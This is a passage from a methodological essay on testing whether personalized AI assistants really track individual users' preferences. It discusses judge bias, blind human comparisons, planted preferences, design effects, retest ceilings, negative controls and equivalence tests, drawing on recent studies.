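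They put more weight on the roughly one in five pairs where an annotator disagreed with the majority. The models predicted the annotator's answer in about 36 to 37 percent of these cases, while predicting the majority's answer scores zero by construction. Zero is too low a baseline because a random guess among three answers is right a third of the time. These figures alone are therefore weak evidence that the models understood the annotators. The comparison with other annotators' examples is more convincing.

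*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared people's rankings of four models with rankings by GPT-4o playing the same people. GPT-4o had each person's demographic details, self-described values and written wishes for how AI should behave. Its rankings reproduced the models' overall popularity almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 in two versions of the experiment. It identified a person's favourite model 40.1 percent of the time when it read that person's real conversations and 32.3 percent of the time when it held its own. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8 percent of the time.

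Random guessing would identify a person's top-ranked model 25 percent of the time, but the average-person baseline is higher. The odds that Kirk and colleagues report imply that the most popular model came first in about a third of human rankings, so always naming that model would have done about as well as GPT-4o did after its own conversations. A judge can match the models' overall popularity almost perfectly with almost no information about individuals. In the version with real conversations, GPT-4o even reversed the order of the top two models, and the comparison between those two matters most for a tracking claim because one was personalized and the other was trained on everyone's preferences.

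Model judges can also rate personalization far more highly than users do. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) presents a research assistant that suggests how to tailor a report to a scientist's earlier papers. Model judges given a simulated user's profile chose the tailored suggestions over generic ones 91 to 95 percent of the time, but five real users of an early version liked about 60 percent of each kind. In later interviews with 21 users, model judges never predicted satisfaction better than always guessing the most common answer. Balepur and colleagues also found that only two of 31 personalization papers at a 2025 language technology conference studied real end users.

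*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found a similar difference with newer judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Human raters considered 54.6 percent of personalized replies no better than generic ones, and every model judge gave higher scores than the humans did. The best judge's scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.37. The raters were not the users the replies were written for, and their ratings correlated with each other at only 0.33, so some of the judges' low correlation reflects disagreement among the humans.

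The scores are inflated partly because several judges reward a reply for mentioning a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", even if the rest is generic. Human raters were almost indifferent to such mentions. Models that mentioned user facts more often in their own replies also tended to reward them more as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the five models. *APM* (2026) reports that a judge gives higher scores to wording that merely imitates personalization, even when there is no information about the user.

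Reassigning outputs among people cancels a judge's general tendency to score long replies higher, but not its tendency to reward replies that mention details from a person's profile. A mention of machine learning fits only the profiles that include it, so it raises the scores of matched pairs in particular. A developer can delete such mentions before scoring and check whether the gap between matched and reassigned pairs remains.

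Judges also struggle to tell when a reply should use a person's history. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), five model judges were unreliable across 403 scenarios even with the full history, and people did substantially better. When a reply made too little use of the history, the models often noticed a problem but got its direction wrong. Simple interests may be easier to judge, but models still make errors. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared a model's judgments with those of 47 listeners. For 17 percent of episodes, the model found a match with the listener's interests and the listener did not.

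Several of these studies used models that are now old. He and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o with a simple prompt. Current models may predict individuals better, but a developer who relies on one still has to check its predictions against real users' choices.

### Letting the person choose

The most direct way to score the fit is to have the person choose between new replies without knowing which one was personalized. Kirk and colleagues ran such an experiment with 530 people who had rated AI replies two years earlier. Each person wrote new prompts and saw replies from four unlabelled models in random positions.

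| Model | Chosen as the best first reply |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with a component learned from the person's own ratings | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% |
| No steering | 22.0% |
| Prompt containing information about the person | 17.7% |

The second model, an average-person baseline, accounts for 6.5 of the 9.8 points by which the personalized model beat no steering. The remaining 3.3 points were of borderline significance (p = 0.045, or 0.054 after correction for multiple tests). After longer conversations, people did not rank either model first significantly more often, although they rated the personalized model 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. No participant saw replies made with another participant's component, so the experiment cannot show directly how much of the small advantage depended on matching the component to the person.

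Without these controls, even human choices are hard to interpret. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants preferred a personalized assistant's reply to a non-personalized one in 62 percent of comparisons. The order was random, but the personalized assistant may have written replies that most people would prefer.

#### Controls for length and format

Reply length could also explain why people choose a steered model's replies. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, first replies averaged 355 characters for the fine-tuned models and 306 for the unsteered one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57, so the 49-character difference would multiply them by about 1.25. The observed odds relative to the unsteered model were 1.46 for the personalized model and 1.31 for the one trained on everyone's ratings. Much of the gain over the unsteered model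 may come from length, although the personalized model kept a significant lead after adjustment for length. Length doesn't explain the difference between the two fine-tuned models, since their replies were about equally long.

Adjusting for length can also remove a real preference. If Ben likes short replies and steering shortens them, forcing all replies to the same length removes that improvement. A developer should report results with and without the adjustment. For formatting, the developer can recompute the score without the most influential feature, as Fradkin and colleagues did with links, or score each preference separately, which makes it easier to see whether one feature produced the result.

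#### A scorer fitted on separate data

When collecting enough new choices is too expensive, a developer can split each person's past choices, use one half for steering and fit the scorer to the other. In the example of users who don't care about tables, this lowers the false match from 59 percent to 50. The developer has to split the choices before any other step, because a profile written from all of them would carry information from the scoring half into the steering.

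Fitting the steering and the scorer to separate data doesn't correct assumptions they share. Two preference models fitted to different votes will both overvalue replies with broken links if neither checks whether links work. The developer should therefore have some users choose blindly between new replies, and test whether the scorer predicts their choices better than either the average person's answer or each user's own most frequent answer. Using earlier choices for steering and later ones for the test also checks whether a user's preferences last.

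## Checking that the test can find tracking that is there

Even with a sound scorer, a null result can mean either that the steering does not track anyone's preferences or that the test is too weak to detect tracking. An analyst can tell these apart by planting a known preference in the data and checking whether the test finds it. It also helps to run the test on data with no tracking, and to measure how consistently people repeat their own answers, since no model can predict the changes between repeats.

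### A null result on two real datasets

Eldagla and colleagues ran such checks on their own null result. Their reward model gives each user the population's weights w̄ plus a personal term δ_u. They fitted it to PRISM, where 1,029 users had a median of 15 held-out pairs of replies each, and to Community Alignment, a larger collection of choices between AI replies. They used 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each, and held out about a fifth of the pairs.

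They predicted each user's held-out choices using separate reward directions fitted to that user, to the whole population, and to a randomly chosen other user. On both datasets, the difference in accuracy between a user's own direction and another user's was about 0.00. On Community Alignment, the full model was about three percentage points more accurate than the pretrained reward model it started from. But setting every personal term to zero changed its accuracy by less than 0.001, so the whole gain came from shared preferences.

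The method limits the size of the personal terms, which might have suppressed a real effect. Removing the limit made no difference, and neither did keeping only the 141 users with at least 200 pairs. For 60 new users, fitting only the personal term while keeping the shared part fixed was slightly worse than using the population's direction, by 0.012 with five choices per user and 0.005 with 50.

### Planted preferences in artificial data

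Eldagla and colleagues built 60 artificial users to test whether the method could detect personal preferences. A language model wrote 1,200 replies to 60 prompts. Each user had known weights for the qualities they liked and disliked in a reply, and these weights determined which reply they chose from each pair. Users disagreed on 37 percent of the distinct pairs, so no single direction could predict everyone's choices.

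All the users judged the same replies. If each user had judged replies written specially for them, a model could have scored well by recognizing those replies, without learning what anyone liked. The researchers also held out whole prompts, so the model could not memorize which reply to a prompt usually won.

| Direction used to predict a user's choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 0.48 |
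| One direction for everyone | 0.52 |
| The user's own fitted direction | 0.91 |
| The user's true, planted direction | 1.00 |

Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction scored 0.40 higher than another user's. The method can therefore find personal preferences when they are strong and the data are clean.

The artificial data also showed that LoRe could not detect the users' individual preferences with only one basis direction. It scored at chance because it doesn't allow negative weights. With two directions, it scored 0.888 because the second can point the opposite way to the first. This was almost the same as the signed model's score of 0.890 with one direction. An analyst who had tried only the one-direction version of LoRe might have concluded that the users had no individual preferences.

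In a separate test, Eldagla and colleagues checked whether each user's fitted direction was closer to that user's planted direction than to anyone else's. This was true for only about half of the users, so good predictions did not mean that the method had identified the users.

### A planted preference in real data

Real replies are messier, and PRISM has few pairs per user. Eldagla and colleagues therefore planted a preference in PRISM itself. They picked a direction in the space of reply embeddings, removed any existing preference along it, and shifted the embeddings so that half the users favoured one end and the other half favoured the opposite end. Accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83. A user's own direction then scored 0.88, compared with 0.57 for one direction fitted to everyone.

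This shows that about 15 pairs per user can be enough to detect a preference, but the planted preference was easy to find because there were only two kinds of user, with exactly opposite tastes. The model could learn the relevant direction from everyone's choices together, and then only had to infer which end each user preferred. Real tastes may differ in many directions at once.

The planted preference was also strong. At the weaker of the two strengths tested, the shift was half the typical distance between two replies' embeddings. The embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so if replies differed equally in all of them, a single direction would typically account for 1/64 of that distance. Real differences are less evenly spread, but the planted shift would still be unusually large. Making the shift eight times as large didn't improve accuracy, so the method had already reached its limit at the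 weaker strength. The experiment doesn't show how weak a preference must be before the method misses it.

Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be weaker than the planted ones or encoded differently. They tested two datasets and one pretrained reward model, and they limit their conclusion to what their method can recover from these data.

### Replies that are too alike

A test can also miss real preferences when its items give people no chance to express them. If every reply offered to a religious user is secular, that user's choices won't reveal a preference for religious ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the replies of 21 language models. On two major dimensions of values, the models' English replies matched only 41 percent of people's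 preferences. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, none of four replies from the same model favoured traditional values or security-minded "survival" values.

Standard training methods could not learn preferences on these two dimensions from PRISM's replies. All the methods did better when the researchers asked one model to write four replies representing diverse values. Planting a preference in PRISM's embeddings cannot reveal that the original replies differ too little, because the planting itself adds the missing difference.

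Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment with the more varied replies. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal terms there either, even with far more pairs per user, so a lack of variety is unlikely to fully explain their null result, though it could still explain the result on PRISM.

### How precise the scores are

PRISM gives precise results for users as a whole but not for any one user. If pairs are independent, an accuracy of p measured on n pairs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 15 pairs and an accuracy near 0.5, this is about 0.13, so a model could easily predict 10 of a user's 15 choices correctly by guessing. Over all 15,754 held-out pairs, the standard error is only 0.004, which is small enough to distinguish an average accuracy of 0.63 from 0.62.

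But pairs from the same user are not independent, because some people are easier to predict than others. Fifteen choices by one person therefore say less about people in general than one choice by each of 15 people. The variance of the average grows by a factor that the survey statistician Leslie Kish called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

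Here m is the number of pairs per user, and ρ is the share of the variance in correctness that lies between users. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this factor.

| Variance between users (ρ) | Design effect with 15 pairs per user | Standard error over 15,754 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 0.005 |
| 0.20 | 3.8 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.015 |

In the last row, all of a user's pairs give the same result, so the dataset carries no more information than one pair per user. Clustered standard errors estimate the effect of this clustering from the data, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes them as a sliding scale between independent and identical results within a cluster. They need many users to work well. *GYROval* gives a usual minimum of about 50 clusters and reports that with 11 to 20, a test with a nominal 5 percent threshold produces 8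 to 12 percent false positives. *Position* (2025) also finds that error bars based on the normal distribution fail in small evaluations, including clustered ones.

#### The smallest gain a test can detect

A tracking claim depends on the difference between two accuracies, such as those of a user's own direction and the global one. Scoring both directions on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, because pairs on which they make the same prediction cancel out. If they disagree on a share d of n independent pairs, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). With d = 10 percent, this is 0.0025 for PRISM's 15,754 pairs, about half the standard error from testing each direction on a separate set of that size.

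*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest effect that a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting. In large samples, this is about 2.8 standard errors. That would be a gain of 0.007 for PRISM as a whole (0.009 with a design effect of 1.7) and 0.23 for one user with 15 pairs. Detecting a gain of 0.05 for one user would take more than 300 pairs.

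Averaging across users can still hide tracking that benefits only a few of them. If steering improved accuracy by 0.10 for 5 percent of users and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be 0.005, which a test of this size would often miss.

### The retest ceiling

How much tracking a score could possibly show depends on how consistent people are. Let X be a person's deviation from the average answer, T the part that would recur if we asked again, and E the noise, so that X = T + E. Reliability is the share of the variance of X that comes from T. A model's prediction P can't be related to the noise, so

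corr(P, X) = corr(P, T) × √reliability

The first factor is at most 1, so the best possible correlation with a single answer is the square root of its reliability. Ahn and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.61, which gives a maximum correlation of 0.78.

A person's earlier answer falls short of this ceiling because it also contains noise. Two answers by the same person correlate at 0.61, the reliability. A model that exactly captured the stable part of someone's preferences would therefore predict their next answer better than their last answer does.

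Correlations also make tracking look stronger than squared correlations do. Toubia and colleagues' digital twins had a de-meaned R² of 5.28 percent, which was about 9 percent of its ceiling, but the corresponding correlation of 0.23 is 29 percent of its ceiling. A developer who reports a share of the ceiling should therefore name the measure.

#### Ceilings for choices between replies

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how consistently people choose between AI replies. Ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. They were more consistent when they had first called one reply much better (74 percent) than when they had called it slightly better (59 percent).

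Suppose a person picks the reply they really prefer with probability a, independently each time. They make the same choice twice with probability a² + (1 − a)². Setting this to 0.68 gives a = 0.80, the best accuracy a model could reach if every pair were equally difficult. If people were instead certain about 36 percent of the pairs and chose at random for the rest, they would also repeat 68 percent of their choices, but the best possible accuracy would be only 0.68. The best possible accuracy therefore lies between 0.68 and 0.80. This calculation is approximate because participants could also answer "about the same". With 75 comparisons by ten people, the 68 percent is also uncertain by at least ten points either way.

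The time between the two answers can also affect how closely they agree. Kirk and colleagues used the agreement between people's ratings and rankings as their ceiling, but both came from the same session. A passing mood could have affected both, so the agreement may be higher than it would be a week apart. People's general wishes seem more stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions they had written two years earlier of how AI should behave, 92 percent agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although 47 percent edited the text when allowed to.

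#### Dividing by the wrong ceiling

As with the digital twins, dividing a match score by a ceiling is misleading if the score includes the average answer. Suppose again that across items, the average answers have a variance of 3, one person's deviations from them have a variance of 1, and 61 percent of the deviations' variance is stable. The whole answers have a reliability of 3.61/4 = 0.90 and a ceiling of 0.95. Predicting the average answer for everyone gives a correlation of 0.87, which is 91 percent of the ceiling, without using any information about the person. The analyst should subtract the average answers first and then use the ceiling for the deviations, so that predicting the average scores zero.

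### Negative controls

Before interpreting a null result, researchers need to check that the test can find tracking when it is there. For a positive result, they need to check that the test doesn't find tracking everywhere. Epidemiologists use negative controls for this second kind of check. To find out whether a drug's apparent benefit comes from healthier people taking it, they may look for a similar benefit in a disease the drug cannot affect. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a negative control that detects bias. The treatment must not affect the control outcome, and the control outcome must be subject to the same biases as the outcome of interest. The paper also advises researchers to decide in advance what they will count as a null result.

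A developer who suspects that a model judge rewards any mention of the user's job could add "As a nurse, you may know this" to a reply and change nothing else. If the match score rises even though the reply fits the nurse's preferences no better, the judge is biased. Random text would be a poor negative control because it would not trigger the bias.

#### Does changing one preference leave others alone?

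Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested whether a prompt that changes one preference also changes unrelated choices. For example, they described a user as either liking or avoiding risk, and asked the model to choose that user a bright orange or a grey phone case. The prompt also either left out the user's taste in colours, stated a preference, such as liking muted colours, or said that the user had no preference.

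With two options, the measure is how much the probability of choosing one of them shifts when the attitude to risk changes. Ren and colleagues counted a shift of more than 15 percentage points as a failure. A user without a colour preference may choose one case more often than the other, but the probabilities should not depend on the attitude to risk.

Across 477 test situations, five models failed between 0 and 3.6 percent of the time when the prompt stated a colour preference, and between 37.7 and 76.3 percent of the time when it said that the user had no preference. On 160 separately written questions, the failure rate with a no-preference prompt was between 51 and 81 percent. A stated preference makes the test too easy, because the model only has to pick the option that matches it.

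A model that ignored the prompt completely would also leave unrelated choices unchanged, so Ren and colleagues checked that the description of risk still affected decisions about risk. With the neutral statement, the description had almost exactly the same effect as when the prompt did not mention colour. The models followed the intended preference and also let it influence their choices about colour. In some cases, stating a colour preference weakened the intended effect. For one model, a stated preference for muted colours or quiet sounds reduced it to 82 percent of its original size.

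Ren and colleagues also showed that such spillover can distort a measured effect. They asked models to choose between a volatile and a stable investment fund, and told them that the brochure colours were random and that the user had no colour preference. Describing the user as liking risk rather than avoiding it raised the probability of choosing the volatile fund by an average of 95.0 percentage points when that fund had the vivid brochure, and by 69.5 points when the colours were swapped. Three of the five models accounted for most of the difference. Colour could affect a model's choice even when the model correctly reported that the user had no colour preference.

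Reassigning outputs among people would not catch this error, because the output does depend on the person's profile. If Ana likes risk and her assistant therefore recommends bright colours, a judge that also associates risk with bright colours would score the recommendation as a good match. The developer can catch the error by asking Ana which subjects she has no preference about, stating this in her profile, and checking whether steering for her other preferences changes the assistant's choices on those subjects.

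A shift in colour choices is not necessarily wrong when the prompt says nothing about colour, since risk-takers might prefer brighter colours. Ren and colleagues measured whether models followed the prompt, but did not compare the models' choices with real people's. The spillover may also be hard to fix, because stopping the models from reading the description of risk while comparing the options reduced it but also weakened the intended effect.

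### Calibrating the whole analysis

An analyst can combine these checks in a simulation. The analyst first creates datasets that resemble the real data but contain no tracking, for example by fitting a model of shared preferences and using it to generate every user's choices. These datasets keep the real number of users, choices per user and mix of categories. The analyst then runs the complete analysis on, say, 1,000 of them and counts how many test positive for tracking. If the threshold is 5 percent, there should be about 50 false positives, and a count above 65 would suggest that the test is faulty.

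The second step is to add individual preferences of several sizes and count how often the test detects them. The table gives the expected results for a one-sided test on users with 15 pairs each, assuming a personal and a shared model disagree on 10 percent of independent pairs.

| Planted gain in accuracy | Detected with 100 users | Detected with 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.005 | 15% | 61% |
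| 0.01 | 34% | 99% |
| 0.02 | 79% | More than 99% |

A null result would thus be weak evidence against a gain of 0.01 with 100 users, but strong evidence with 1,000. Simulated rates far from those in the table would suggest that the pairs are dependent or that the analysis contains a mistake.

Drug researchers already use such a range of effect sizes. *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* used 160 negative controls, which are outcomes that the treatments should not affect, and made three artificial versions of each, with effect sizes of 1.5, 2 and 4. Researchers build these outcomes from negative controls because real outcomes with a precisely known effect are hard to find, as *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* explains.

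The simulation has to start from the raw data because later processing can reveal which reply was chosen. Eldagla and colleagues found this error in the code that Bose and colleagues released for LoRe, which formatted rejected replies as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and chosen replies as ordinary text. A model could predict the chosen reply from the punctuation, and its accuracy on held-out pairs was about 0.98. After they corrected the formatting, accuracy fell to about 0.59. If an analyst had replaced every choice with a coin toss before the formatting step, the code would still have marked the rejected replies, and an accuracy near 0.98 on random choices would have exposed the error. Randomizing the choices after that step would have given an accuracy of about 0.50 and hidden the error.

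Eldagla and colleagues ran a related check on their corrected data. They reversed each choice with probability one half and refitted the model, and accuracy fell to 0.51 on PRISM and 0.50 on Community Alignment, as it should. But random reversal removes shared preferences along with individual ones, so this check cannot show whether the method mistakes shared preferences for personal ones. Generating choices from a shared model does test for that mistake.

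Simulations can also reveal unexpected errors. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that significance tests on a model judge's raw scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people, probably because such a judge's scores contain so little noise that even a small bias becomes statistically significant. Arawjo corrects the scores with a sample of human ratings, and his software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 items or human ratings.

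Like Gotelli's artificial tables of species, simulated users test a method only against the patterns the analyst built into them. The planted preferences should therefore include weak ones and ones that affect only some topics or users.

### When tracking is small enough to ignore

Failing to detect tracking does not show that it is negligible. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the smallest effect that would matter and testing whether the data rule out anything larger. In the usual version, the analyst sets a lower and an upper bound and runs a one-sided test against each. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes this as assuming that a large enough difference exists in each direction and trying to refute both assumptions. At the 5 percent level, the analyst can call the effect negligible if its 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds.

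Suppose a developer decides that a gain in accuracy of less than 0.01 would not justify storing users' conversations. If the measured gain is 0.002 and the 90 percent interval runs from −0.003 to 0.007, the developer can claim that any average gain is negligible. If the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.024, the gain is still not significant, but the data do not support that claim because the interval includes gains above 0.01.

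Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of items needed when two models answer the same questions:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / margin²

where d is again the share of items on which the models disagree. With d = 10 percent and a margin of 0.01, n is about 6,200 independent pairs. Halving the margin requires four times as many. If the true difference is zero, this gives an 80 percent chance of passing each one-sided test but only a 60 percent chance of passing both. One test is enough to show that any gain from steering is too small to matter. A developer who also needs to rule out harm should replace 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the number to about 8,600.

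A small average difference can hide many changes. Singh compared two compressed versions of a language model whose accuracies on 1,000 maths problems differed by only 0.58 percentage points. Their results differed on 17.7 percent of the problems, but most of the differences cancelled out. Certifying that their accuracies were within two points of each other would have taken 2,730 problems. Singh also examined 16 published claims that compressed models matched the originals, and none came with a numerical margin stated in advance.

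The retest ceiling helps in choosing the margin. If a shared model predicts 67 percent of choices and the ceiling is 80 percent, even perfect tracking could add only 13 points. With a margin of five points, more than a third of that possible gain would count as negligible.

Eldagla and colleagues set no such margin and claimed only that personal terms brought no reliable benefit. For Community Alignment, they reported a near-zero effect of the personal terms, with a standard deviation of 0.0019. That standard deviation describes how much the result varied between fits of the model, not how much it might change with another 200 users, so it does not rule out a gain of 0.01. To claim that the average gain is negligible, they would need a confidence interval that treats users as the units.
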